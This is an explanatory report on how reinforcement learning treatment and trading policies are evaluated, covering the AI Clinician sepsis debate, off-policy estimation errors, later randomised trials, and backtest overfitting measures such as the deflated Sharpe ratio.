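*Confounding by severity* can also make an estimate wrong, even with plenty of matching records. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, so treatment can look harmful when it helps. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, explain this by imagining that all patients are either healthy or sick. In the invented numbers below, which follow the same idea, treatment lowers the death rate of severely ill patients from 60 to 40 percent and makes no difference to the others.

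| | Treated | Deaths among treated | Untreated | Deaths among untreated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately ill | 10 | 1 | 90 | 9 |
| Severely ill | 90 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 100 | 37 | 100 | 15 |

A researcher who cannot see severity in the records finds that 37 percent of treated patients died and only 15 percent of untreated ones. Weighted importance sampling would then predict a death rate of 15 percent for a policy of never treating anyone. The true rate would be 35 percent, compared with 26 percent under the doctors. If the records do show severity, the method correctly predicts 35 percent. Doctors leave only a tenth of severely ill patients untreated, so each of the ten untreated patients in that group gets a weight of 10, while each of the 90 untreated patients who are moderately ill gets a weight of about 1.1.

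The AI Clinician's variables included many signs of severity, but it is unclear how much they missed. According to *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), the core problem in this field is that the sickest patients get different treatment for reasons that the record captures incompletely. Sorting patients into 750 groups loses more information. Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018 that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill. Doctors almost always treat these patients aggressively and many die anyway, so the algorithm recommended something that hardly anyone had tried. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) also reports a bias against aggressive treatment and attributes it to the same cause.

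This bias could explain the AI Clinician's advice to give less fluid. It less easily explains the advice to give more vasopressor, since patients on vasopressors are among the sickest.

Differences in how sick patients were also weaken the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. Gottesman and colleagues plotted death rates against the gap between actual and recommended doses for their own learned policy, and got the same U-shaped curve, with the lowest death rate where the gap was zero. A policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone produced similar curves. The three curves were indistinguishable for vasopressors. Most of the recommended doses were tiny compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so all three curves mainly showed that patients on high doses died more often.

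### The dispute over the estimate

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the 2018 study's own results, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They asked how leaving septic patients untreated could be better on average than treating them, and suspected a fault in the model or the evaluation.

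A few weeks later, the AI Clinician's team replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the zero-drug estimate uses only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They deny that this undermines the AI policy's score. They argue that if a bias towards healthy patients had driven the learning, the policy would mostly have recommended no treatment, but it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave.

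The explanation of the zero-drug score is surely right, and Gottesman and colleagues had seen the same thing in their own data. But it implies that the estimator can rank a dangerous policy above the doctors. Although the AI policy prescribes drugs, the patients whose treatment matched it could have been unusual in some other way, as the patients with short stays were in Gottesman and colleagues' test. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* notes more generally that withholding treatment from critical patients can give a policy a misleadingly high value, because doctors rarely do it and the records of patients who died get almost no weight.

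Jeter and colleagues asked for the program's code in October 2018. When they still did not have it months later, they built their own version. They used 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the records into 1-hour steps. About 40 percent of these patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20 for the doctors' treatment. The best learned policy had a value of about 40. Yet it recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for much of hours 20 to 35.

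Komorowski and colleagues replied that this was a different model trained on a different group of patients, and that one "cherry-picked" case proves nothing about theirs. They found the case odd because the patient's doctors had tolerated a blood pressure of about 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. They also objected to leaving out patients who never received one of the drugs, since deciding whether to start a drug is among the hardest decisions in medicine. These are good reasons not to attribute the untreated low pressure to the AI Clinician, but the reimplementation still shows that a similarly built policy can get a high score while giving advice that few doctors would follow.

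The two teams also disagreed about patients who die despite good care. Jeter and colleagues argued that such deaths count against the doctors but not against a program that would have acted differently, because the program's weight for those records is close to zero. The AI Clinician team replied that disagreement removes a record whichever side was right, so the method does not favour the program. This is true of a single record, but it does not guarantee that the removed records resemble the remaining ones. Sicker patients tend to need more decisions, and each decision is another chance for a disagreement that removes the record.

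In defence of the policy's safety, Komorowski and colleagues reported that doctors took the advised action more than 5 percent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237 states, though, doctors took it 5 percent of the time or less. An estimate based on whole stays needs records in which the doctors' actions match the policy's advice at every step. If doctors choose the advised dose 5 percent of the time at each of three steps, only about one record in 8,000 will match at all three.

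They also tested the model behind the policy by simulating 2.5 million patients treated as doctors would treat them. The simulated death rate was 22.47 percent, compared with a real rate of 22.5 percent, and the lengths of stay were also close. This answers the complaint that nobody had checked the model's fit, but only for the doctors' usual choices, which appear often in the data. The test cannot confirm the predictions for rare doses, which matter most when the policy disagrees with the doctors.

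Jeter and colleagues worried more specifically that the 4-hour steps could mislead the program. A patient's blood pressure can collapse, respond to a vasopressor and recover within one step. The summary of that step may then show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose, so the program could learn to give vasopressors to people with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. Sun and Tang later compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours in otherwise identical set-ups. Policies learned with 1-hour and 2-hour steps did best overall with the more stable of two training methods, but the differences were small. Tested on 4-hour data, the four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9, against 94.1 for the doctors. Sun and Tang also relied on off-policy evaluation, so their comparison cannot show whether the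 coarse steps would lead to harmful doses.

### The dispute over the reward

Jeter and colleagues argued that the AI Clinician could not learn the basic link between these drugs and blood pressure because it was rewarded only for survival. Doctors try to balance long-term survival with short-term aims such as adequate blood pressure and urine output. A program that ignores the short-term aims might leave low blood pressure untreated, or give vasopressors to patients who do not need them.

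Komorowski and colleagues replied that survival is what matters to patients. Randomised trials had found no difference in death rates between different blood-pressure targets, and treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels had sometimes worsened long-term survival. They added that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". In their 2019 guidelines, Gottesman and colleagues similarly warn that a program rewarded only for reaching blood-pressure targets might overdose patients on vasopressors.

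On this point the reply is stronger than the objection. Blood pressure is a proxy, and putting it in the reward would have created a new opportunity for reward hacking. An overseer can still ask why a policy leaves a patient's blood pressure low for hours, without rewarding the policy for raising it. Part of the objection is really about estimation. When the only reward comes at the end of a stay, it is hard to tell which of a dozen decisions helped, and intermediate measurements could make that easier.

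The reward measured patient outcomes incompletely, a problem that got less attention. The second database had no 90-day follow-up, so survival there meant leaving hospital alive. In MIMIC-III, 11.3 percent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 percent died within 90 days, which suggests that counting only hospital deaths misses about two in five deaths within 90 days. Neither measure covers permanent organ damage or quality of life after recovery.

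The teams also disagreed about how far to trust the doctors. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor, and inferred that these patients did not need the program. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this treats doctors as the gold standard. Under their policy, more patients would receive a low dose of vasopressor, and patients would receive less fluid. If that advice is right, the AI Clinician had found something the doctors missed, but the records contain little direct evidence either way because doctors seldom treated patients that way.

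### The quarrel over feature importance

The 2018 study called the policy's decisions "clinically interpretable". To support this, the team trained one statistical model to predict when doctors gave each drug and another to predict when the AI policy would give it. They then measured how much each patient variable contributed to the predictions, known as its *feature importance*. Sensible clinical variables ranked highest.

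Jeter and colleagues responded with a hypothetical policy that copies the doctors for patients with few other illnesses and withdraws treatment from patients with many. Feature importance would show that other illnesses matter to this policy, but not the medical reasons for any particular dose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method's whole purpose was to find out which variables lead to a decision, and agreed that it does not explain an individual patient's treatment. They were also right to reject a claim that the variable rankings for the doctors and the program should be almost identical, since the two models predict different decisions.

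This kind of ranking can reveal that a policy depends on something irrelevant. It is weak evidence that the doses are good, because it does not show the direction of an effect. Blood pressure would also rank near the top for a policy that gave vasopressors only to patients with high blood pressure.

### Which error carried more weight

Most of the serious objections concern estimation error. They include the small number of patients whose treatment matched the policy's recommendations, the high score for giving no drugs, confounding by severity, rare doses and coarse time steps. The objection that the reward left out short-term physiology, organ damage and deaths after discharge concerns reward error. The estimation objections were stronger, because survival is already close to the true objective and a better reward would not have added matching patients to the records.

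The two kinds of error can be hard to separate in practice. In the stroke study, Rhee rewarded a learned policy mainly for low disability after three months, with a penalty for early deterioration. The policy appeared to beat the doctors by a small but statistically significant 0.0101. Rhee then subtracted from the reward the disability and deterioration that could be predicted before treatment, and the advantage shrank to 0.0025, which was no longer significant. Rhee calls the problem *reward-embedded confounding* because the reward measured both how ill patients were before treatment and how well treatment worked.

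Much of this apparent reward error was probably estimation error. Subtracting an amount fixed before treatment lowers every policy's average return equally, so it cannot change the true gap between two policies. If the estimated gap changes, the estimate was reflecting differences in how sick patients were before treatment. The argument is not exact here because the new reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery.

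Komorowski and colleagues accepted in 2019 that the AI Clinician might have learned some incorrect decisions. They described it as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use as a medical device and needed testing on new patients.

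## What has later evidence shown about the AI Clinician's advice?

The AI Clinician's developers published their code, so other researchers could rebuild the program and examine its advice. Ji and colleagues did this in 2020 with 20,090 admissions from MIMIC-III, the Boston database that supplied the original training data. The developers had dismissed Jeter and colleagues' version as a different model trained on different patients. That objection is much weaker against Ji and colleagues' version, because they followed the developers' code for selecting patients and building the model.

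### Checking the advice against patients' notes

Ji and colleagues call their method *trajectory inspection*. The AI Clinician contains a model of how patients move between its 750 states. The researchers use this model to simulate what would happen to a real patient under the recommended doses, starting from that patient's state, and compare the simulations with the patient's hospital notes. They couldn't do this for thousands of patients, so they picked out recommendations that were far more aggressive than usual care and predictions that were far better than the actual outcomes.

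In 15 states, doctors had chosen the action the policy recommended at most 1 percent of the time. The researchers examined one of these states, which appeared 632 times in the training data. Its patients had mostly normal measurements, apart from a slightly raised white blood cell count. The doctors' most common choice, made 161 times, was no vasopressor and 30 cc of fluid over four hours, about enough to keep the drip line open. The policy recommended 848 cc of fluid plus a vasopressor, a combination doctors had used six times.

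One patient in this state had just had heart bypass surgery. About 12 hours into her stay, staff noted signs of *pulmonary oedema*, or fluid in the lungs. By hour 20 her doctors had stopped or greatly reduced both treatments, and they later gave her drugs to remove fluid. She went home in good condition five days after the operation. At hour 20 the policy would have restarted both treatments at larger doses, which would probably have made the oedema worse.

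Ji and colleagues chose another patient because the model's predictions for him were so optimistic. He had collapsed, and doctors found a large tumour in his lung. He died within 90 days, but he survived in all five simulations, two of which ended after only four hours. Different doses of fluid and vasopressor could hardly have saved him from lung cancer. He, his family and his doctors eventually chose comfort care, so the researchers also question the reward, which counted only survival.

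### The faults behind the odd cases

Two cases picked for being suspicious cannot show how often the policy goes wrong, so Ji and colleagues looked for the causes of its errors in the whole dataset. One cause was small samples. In one example, all six patients who received the aggressive treatment survived, while 13 of the 161 who received the usual treatment died. If the aggressive treatment were only as good as the usual one, all six patients would still survive about 60 percent of the time. The developers' safeguard removed only actions seen fewer than five times in a state, so it kept this one.

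The same thing happened in many other states. In the 100 states where doctors had used the recommended action least, they had used it an average of 6.4 times, compared with 154.5 times for their most common choice. These states accounted for 26 percent of the steps in the training data. Doctors most often gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose.

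The policy's preference for vasopressors, which confounding by severity does not easily explain, may come partly from choosing rarely used actions because the few patients who received them happened to survive. Of the program's 25 actions, 20 include a vasopressor. Where doctors usually give none, 20 of the 24 alternatives to their usual action (83 percent) include one. A policy that chose rare actions for this reason would therefore often recommend vasopressors, even if the drugs had no extra benefit.

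The simulations also ended too early because of how the developers handled long stays. The records stopped after 20 steps, and the code then moved every remaining patient to "survived" or "died", even those still in intensive care. Since the model does not track how long a patient has been in intensive care, it spreads these artificial endings over the whole stay. Suppose every patient remains in one state for 20 steps and then reaches the cut-off. One in 20 steps from that state leads to an ending, so the model predicts a 5 percent chance of an ending at every step. About 14 percent of its simulated patients would reach an ending within three steps, although every original patient stayed for 20.

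In this example the average simulated stay is still 20 steps, as long as every simulation can run to its end. This weakens one of the developers' replies to their critics, that simulated stays had about the right average length. Ji and colleagues point out that an average can hide this kind of mismatch, which they found by comparing the full distributions.

In the model's simulations, patients also often left intensive care while still on vasopressors. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them for a while before discharging them. Among stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 percent of the simulated ones had a vasopressor dose in the last step, compared with 4.9 percent in the training data. The 4-hour steps may be partly responsible, because the program recorded the highest dose in each step, even if the patient stopped needing the drug an hour later.

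Most of these faults produce estimation error. They could lead the program to recommend an aggressive treatment, and predict that it would work, for reasons unrelated to medicine, but they do not show that every unusual recommendation was wrong.

### How much the advice depends on the set-up

A real discovery about sepsis should not depend on small choices in how researchers build the program. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020) tested this on a sepsis policy that used a neural network instead of the AI Clinician's 750 states. The researchers varied the reward, the patient measurements, the time-step length, the network design and the *random seed*, the number that sets the random choices during training. These changes could alter the learned policy significantly. Varying the seed is the most informative test because the seed carries no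 information about patients, so if changing it changes a patient's recommended dose, the data did not determine that dose.

*Position* (2024), a paper calling for a reassessment of reinforcement learning in medicine, reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. The ranking of the algorithms depended on the evaluation measure and on how the researchers had defined states, actions and rewards. In some set-ups, a random policy scored higher than the learned ones. A developer who tries many combinations and reports the best one could therefore easily find an apparent improvement on doctors.

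Timing causes a subtler problem. Jeter and colleagues worried that a 4-hour summary could hide a drop in blood pressure that a vasopressor had already corrected. *Off by a beat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the misaligned timing behind this. If researchers take the state and the action from the same 4-hour block, the state already includes some of the drug's effects. At the bedside, the policy would have to choose a dose before those effects appeared, a situation it would have learned little about. Pairing each dose with the state from the previous block avoids this, but the measurements may then be several hours old.

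Testing on records with the same misalignment is unlikely to reveal the fault. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) demonstrates a similar problem in a simple navigation task and a diabetes simulator, where researchers can run a policy and measure its true performance. Policies trained on records that had been forced into fixed time steps did significantly worse when run live, and standard off-policy evaluation could miss the drop. A related simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, warns that such overestimates could lead to a clinical trial that isn't justified. Neither study simulated sepsis, so the size of the effect there is unknown. For sepsis, Sun and Tang found that the effect of step length varied with the training set-up and that 1-hour and 2-hour steps produced the best and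 most stable policies, but they too had to rely on off-policy evaluation.

### Four hazards and a new reward

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), a team that included three of the AI Clinician's developers, checked its safety in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They asked clinical experts to help define four decisions that are usually dangerous. The team then compared how often doctors made these decisions with how often the AI Clinician recommended them, using 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use *central venous pressure*, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough sign of how much fluid is in the circulation.

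| Hazard | Times the situation arose | How often doctors made the hazardous choice |
|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid when arterial pressure is below 55 mmHg | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| The maximum vasopressor dose when arterial pressure is above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid when arterial and central venous pressure are both low | 661 | 53.9% |
| The maximum fluid dose when arterial pressure is normal, central venous pressure is high and more than 10 litres have built up | 9,409 | 37.4% |

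The AI Clinician recommended fewer hazardous choices than the doctors made in three of the four situations. The difference in the third row of the table was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices (2.2 percent of all decision points), and the program recommended 20,079 (2.0 percent).

The team then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous choice and retrained the program. The new policy recommended 18,929 hazardous choices, 12 percent fewer than the doctors made but only 6 percent fewer than the original program recommended. A penalty of 30 still allows a hazardous choice if the model predicts a large enough gain in survival. Survival earns 100 points and death loses 100, so, ignoring discounting, a gain of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival offsets the penalty. When the fusion physicists disliked how a controller used certain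 coils, they instead removed those coils from its available actions.

The comparison with doctors is hard to interpret because some of the doctors' "hazardous" choices were probably right, and a program should get no credit for avoiding those. Doctors left more than half of the patients with dangerously low blood pressure almost untreated, and carelessness is an unlikely explanation. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, but accept that some dying patients probably remained. Doctors were also more likely to leave low pressure untreated in patients whose organs were working fairly well, perhaps because they judged that these patients could tolerate it. Doctors may also keep blood pressure high deliberately, for instance after certain brain haemorrhages.

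A policy can also pass this check and still give bad advice. The 848 cc of fluid recommended for the bypass patient comes to 212 ml an hour, below the 240 ml an hour at which the fourth hazard's maximum fluid dose begins. The recommended vasopressor dose was also far below the maximum. The recommendation therefore matched none of the four hazards, even though the patient already had signs of fluid in her lungs. Festor and colleagues list giving fluid to patients with pulmonary oedema or heart failure among the hazards that a finished system would have to cover.

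Their estimates of overall performance deserve even less trust. The doctors' policy had a value of 0, the original AI policy 99.5 and the retrained one 90. If the rewards for survival and death were still +100 and −100, a value of 0 would mean that about half the doctors' patients died, but fewer than one in five died in the original study. A value of 99.5 would mean that at most one patient in 400 died under the AI policy. The hazard counts are better evidence because they do not depend on predicting what would have happened to patients.

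### From old records to the bedside

The most direct evidence would come from using the program in hospitals. The developers planned a *shadow-mode* study called XP1, in which the program makes recommendations for current patients without influencing their care, and a bedside study called XP2. Neither appears to have reported whether patients do better when doctors follow the advice. A shadow-mode study could not test this, since the patients receive their doctors' usual treatment, but it can show how often the program would give alarming advice and whether it works when measurements are late or missing.

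### Was the general direction right?

On average, the AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Three large randomised trials have since compared strategies that differ in roughly this way. Randomisation removes the main weakness of the hospital records because chance, rather than the severity of the illness, determines who gets which treatment.

The CLASSIC trial (2022) enrolled intensive care patients with septic shock, the form of sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure, who had already received at least one litre of fluid. One group then received fluid only under restricted conditions, and the other received standard care. The restricted group received a median of 1.8 litres in intensive care, and the standard group 3.8 litres. The CLOVERS trial (2023), in the United States, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid and later vasopressors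 over 24 hours. The two groups differed by about 2.1 litres of fluid.

ARISE FLUIDS, the newest of the three, took place in emergency departments at 51 hospitals in Australia, New Zealand and Ireland. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026) report in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock* that the early-vasopressor group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first 24 hours. The share of patients given a vasopressor was 18.9 percentage points higher in that group.

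| Trial | Patients enrolled | Primary outcome | Less fluid | More fluid | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC | 1,554 | Death within 90 days | 42.3% | 42.1% | 0.1 points, adjusted (−4.7 to 4.9) |
| CLOVERS | 1,563 | Death before discharge home, by day 90 | 14.0% | 14.9% | −0.9 points (−4.4 to 2.6) |
| ARISE FLUIDS | 1,000 | Median days alive and out of hospital, to day 90 | 76 | 76 | 0.0 days (−2.7 to 2.7) |

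None of the trials found a significant difference in its primary outcome. In CLASSIC, serious adverse events were about equally common with less fluid (29.4 percent) and standard care (30.8 percent), according to Medical Xpress' *No fewer deaths seen with restricted IV fluid for septic shock* (2022). In ARISE FLUIDS, pulmonary oedema occurred in 0.6 percent of the early-vasopressor group (about 3 patients) and 5.0 percent of the other group (about 24). This difference gives some support to the AI Clinician's preference for less fluid. Peter Jones, who led the study in New Zealand, concludes in MRINZ's *Landmark Australasian Study Finds No Survival Benefit from Earlier Vasopressors* that doctors can use either approach, depending on the patient.

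Two intensive-care specialists who reviewed ARISE FLUIDS for a McMaster University service noted that more patients died in the early-vasopressor group, though the difference was not statistically significant. One worried that counting days alive and out of hospital hides this difference. The trial was too small to rule out a modest effect on deaths in either direction.

These trials tested a general strategy, not the AI Clinician's individual doses. They also concerned particular stages of treatment, and CLASSIC did not set out to change vasopressor use. A strategy can help some patients even if it makes no difference on average. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient, and less fluid saves 4 in every 100 of one type and kills 4 in every 100 of the other. A trial would find no difference overall, but a program that could tell the types apart would save 2 lives per 100 patients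 compared with giving everyone more fluid.

The 2018 estimate implied that the AI Clinician's policy would at least halve the number of deaths. The largest reduction in deaths from giving less fluid that fits the trials' confidence intervals is 4.7 percentage points from 42.1 percent in CLASSIC, or about a ninth, and 4.4 points from 14.9 percent in CLOVERS, or about three tenths. A general shift towards less fluid and earlier vasopressors is therefore very unlikely to halve deaths among patients like these. Nearly all of such a large advantage would have to come from matching doses to individual patients, and the dose that Ji and colleagues traced in detail was based on six cases.

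### A narrower question about vasopressin

Later researchers have applied reinforcement learning to a narrower decision. Doctors usually treat septic shock first with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add another, vasopressin, but they disagree about when. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), using records of 14,453 patients from 232 hospitals. Because some doctors start vasopressin early and others late, the records contain many examples of both choices.

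The learned rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of the patients used to test it, compared with 31 percent under their doctors. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment agreed with the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent interval 0.73 to 0.91). This advantage is much smaller than the one estimated for the AI Clinician, and so more believable. But it still comes from comparing patients whose doctors had reasons for treating them differently, and adjustment can only account for reasons that appear in the records.

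A randomised trial, VASSPR, has since tested the general idea of starting vasopressin earlier. It compared a lower and a higher threshold for adding the drug in 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Whole hospitals were randomised to one strategy and later switched to the other, according to the University of Aberdeen's description. Under the lower threshold, doctors were advised to add vasopressin once the other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, according to BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*. Survival and recovery over 28 days did not differ significantly, according to Europa Press' *administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026). Shock caused by a failing heart was slightly more common with the earlier start.

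VASSPR tested a threshold based only on the dose of other vasopressors, while the OVISS rule could use more information about each patient, so the trial did not test the rule itself. Still, if giving vasopressin earlier were generally as helpful as the odds ratio suggests, a trial of nearly 4,000 people should probably have shown some sign of it. Perhaps it did not because too few patients' treatment changed, or because the benefit depends on details that a single threshold ignores. The simplest explanation is that patients whose treatment matched the rule were already more likely to survive.

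### Sepsis policies in 2026

Newer studies try to fix specific faults in this work. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) examines what programs learn from patients whose doctors have stopped active treatment. These patients' vasopressor doses fall as their condition worsens, and a program may copy this pattern without accounting for the switch to comfort care. The researchers check for this by changing one measurement in a patient's record and observing how the recommended dose changes. One program lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, although rising lactate may mean that tissues are short of oxygen. A second program, with added safeguards, did not. Unlike off-policy evaluation, this check doesn't require an estimate of how many patients would have survived, but it relies on treatment guidelines being right.

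*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) bases its reward on discharge summaries, the accounts that doctors write when a patient leaves hospital. It uses summaries from 25,370 intensive-care stays to learn which courses of illness went better than others. A summary can describe a difficult recovery that a record of survival would miss. It may also describe how ill the patient was on arrival, in which case the learned reward could have the same fault as the reward in Rhee's stroke study.

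Other researchers have concentrated on evaluation. Pei and colleagues set aside 500 patients for a final test and used another 571 from a hospital in Beijing, which can show whether a policy suits only the habits of one American hospital. They evaluated their policy with *fitted Q evaluation*, in which a model learns from the records to predict the return a policy would earn. They trained these models separately from the one that had helped select the treatments, so that the policy would not be evaluated by the same model it was chosen to score well on. Pérez-Roig and colleagues (2026) applied two evaluation methods to 36,872 stays. Using more than one method is sensible because Gottesman and colleagues had found that a learned policy could beat the doctors under one method and not under another. Two methods can still give the same wrong answer if the records omit why doctors treated some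 patients differently.

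## When is a trading algorithm's profit real?

Trading policies are easier to evaluate than sepsis treatments. Nobody can know how a patient would have fared on a different dose, but market prices are on record and a small order hardly moves them, so anyone can calculate what a different series of trades would have earned. The reward, profit, is also close to what investors want. But a trading policy with an excellent record can still lose money or do something its owners would forbid. The record may be the luckiest of thousands, or it may end just before a heavy loss. The profit may also be real but come from rigging the market.

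### Backtests and the Sharpe ratio

Traders call a policy a *strategy*. A simple one is to buy the shares that rose most over the past year, hold them for a month and repeat. A *backtest* is a simulation that runs a strategy on past prices and adds up what it would have gained or lost. This section uses "return" in its finance sense, the percentage gain over a period.

A trader can raise the average return just by borrowing money and betting more, so investors compare returns with risk. The usual measure is the *Sharpe ratio*,

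S = average excess return / standard deviation of excess returns,

where the excess return is the return above that of a safe investment, such as short-term government debt. A strategy that averages an excess return of 1 percent a month, with a standard deviation of 4 percent, has a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.25. Over a year the average grows by a factor of 12, but the standard deviation grows only by √12 if the months are independent. The annual ratio is therefore 0.25 × √12, or about 0.87. The long-run figure for the US stock market is somewhere around 0.4.

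A backtest measures this ratio with error. For a worthless strategy, one with a true ratio of zero, the standard error of the annual figure is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of years. Five years of data give a standard error of 0.45, so a worthless strategy shows a ratio above 0.9 about 2 percent of the time. Someone who tests a thousand worthless strategies will therefore find about 20 with ratios that high.

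### Why the best backtest disappoints

Suppose a firm tests several strategies. Strategy i has a true value μᵢ, and its backtest gives an estimate Vᵢ with an error that averages zero. The firm chooses the strategy with the highest estimate. Call the chosen strategy c and the one that is truly best b. V_c is never below V_b, or the firm would have chosen b. Taking averages over the possible errors,

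average V_c ≥ average V_b = μ_b ≥ average μ_c.

Although each estimate is unbiased, the chosen strategy's estimate is therefore too high on average unless the errors never affect the choice. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*.

According to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, the average disappointment with three equally good options is 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With 30 options, it is about 2. The disappointment is smaller when the options really differ. If three options are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best one 73 percent of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The original paper put the disappointment at only 0.22 because of a simulation error.

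Searching for a trading strategy is close to the worst case, since most candidates are probably worth little. The highest of 1,000 independent, normally distributed errors averages 3.24 standard errors above zero. With five years of data, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.447, so the best of 1,000 worthless strategies will show a ratio of about 3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45, more than three times the stock market's.

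| Number of worthless strategies | Average best Sharpe ratio, 5 years of data | Average best Sharpe ratio, 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 1.45 | 0.72 |

The AI Clinician's developers faced the same problem when they kept the best of 500 policies. The policies' estimated values were correlated because they came from the same hospital records, so luck probably inflated the best estimate less than it would have with 500 independent policies. A learning program that adjusts a trading strategy thousands of times also tries many near-copies, which makes it hard to count how many independent trials it has run.

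### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand, which they call "disciplined skepticism". Suppose the true values of strategies vary around a mean m with variance τ², and backtests add noise with variance σ². If both are normally distributed, the best estimate of a strategy's true value is

m + B × (V − m), where B = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

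B is the share of the variation between backtests that reflects real differences between strategies. If the true Sharpe ratios average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3, τ² is 0.09. Five years of data give a noise variance of 0.2, so B is 0.09 / 0.29 = 0.31, and a backtested ratio of 1.45 shrinks to 0.45. With 20 years of data, the noise variance is 0.05 and the same ratio shrinks to 0.93. If all the strategies are worthless, τ² is zero and every estimate shrinks to zero.

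When all the backtests are equally noisy, shrinkage changes what the firm should expect but not which strategy it should pick. When some are noisier than others, shrinkage can change the choice too. In a comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a reader describes ten boxes of gold coins. One box has a label of 50 that is nearly exact, and the other nine have rough labels, the highest of which is 60. The box labeled 60 looks best, but each of those nine boxes holds 45 coins, so the box labeled 50 is the better choice.

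Other readers objected that the method only moves the difficulty to the choice of m and τ². This is a serious problem for a single unusual decision, but a firm with 1,000 backtests can estimate τ² from the backtests themselves. If their Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.29 and noise alone would produce a variance of 0.2, real differences between the strategies account for about 0.09. If the variance is only 0.2, the firm has no evidence that any of the strategies is better than the others.

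### Correcting for the search

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, offer a test that allows for the number of trials and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. The first step is to calculate S₀, the ratio that the best of N worthless strategies would reach on average:

S₀ = s × [(1 − g) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + g × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))].

Here s is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across all the trials, g is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 1,000 trials the bracket comes to 3.26, close to the exact 3.24. The second step compares the winning strategy's ratio S with S₀:

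deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(S − S₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − k₃S + (k₄ − 1)S²/4)].

T is the number of periods, and S and S₀ are per-period ratios. The *skewness* k₃ is negative when large losses stand out more than large gains. The *kurtosis* k₄ is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are more common.

Suppose the best of 1,000 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 2 over 60 months. Its monthly ratio is 0.58, and S₀ is 0.42. With normal returns, the deflated ratio is 0.87, below the conventional threshold of 0.95. With a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, it falls to 0.76. If the firm had tested only this one strategy, S₀ would be zero and the deflated ratio would be above 0.999 with normal returns.

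*Backtesting and Validation*, a course chapter, describes the result as a probability of genuine skill, but it is closer to one minus a p-value. It measures how surprising the record would be if the strategy were only the luckiest of a worthless set. The chance that the strategy works also depends on how common good strategies are. Harvey (2013) uses a related method to calculate a "haircut" for a reported Sharpe ratio. Both methods need an accurate count of the trials, including those that the developers abandoned early.

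Bailey, López de Prado and co-authors also devised the *probability of backtest overfitting*, which tests how a firm selects its strategies. The firm divides the record into, say, 16 blocks of time, picks the strategy that did best in eight of them, and checks how that strategy ranks in the other eight. It repeats this for all 12,870 ways of choosing eight blocks. The probability of overfitting is the share of cases in which the chosen strategy ranks in the bottom half on the other blocks. For worthless strategies this is about 50 percent, because a strategy's rank in one half of the record doesn't predict its rank in the other. *Backtesting and Validation* uses a rejection threshold of 5 percent. Since all the blocks come from the same years, a strategy can pass this test and still fail when the market changes.

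### What happened to published discoveries

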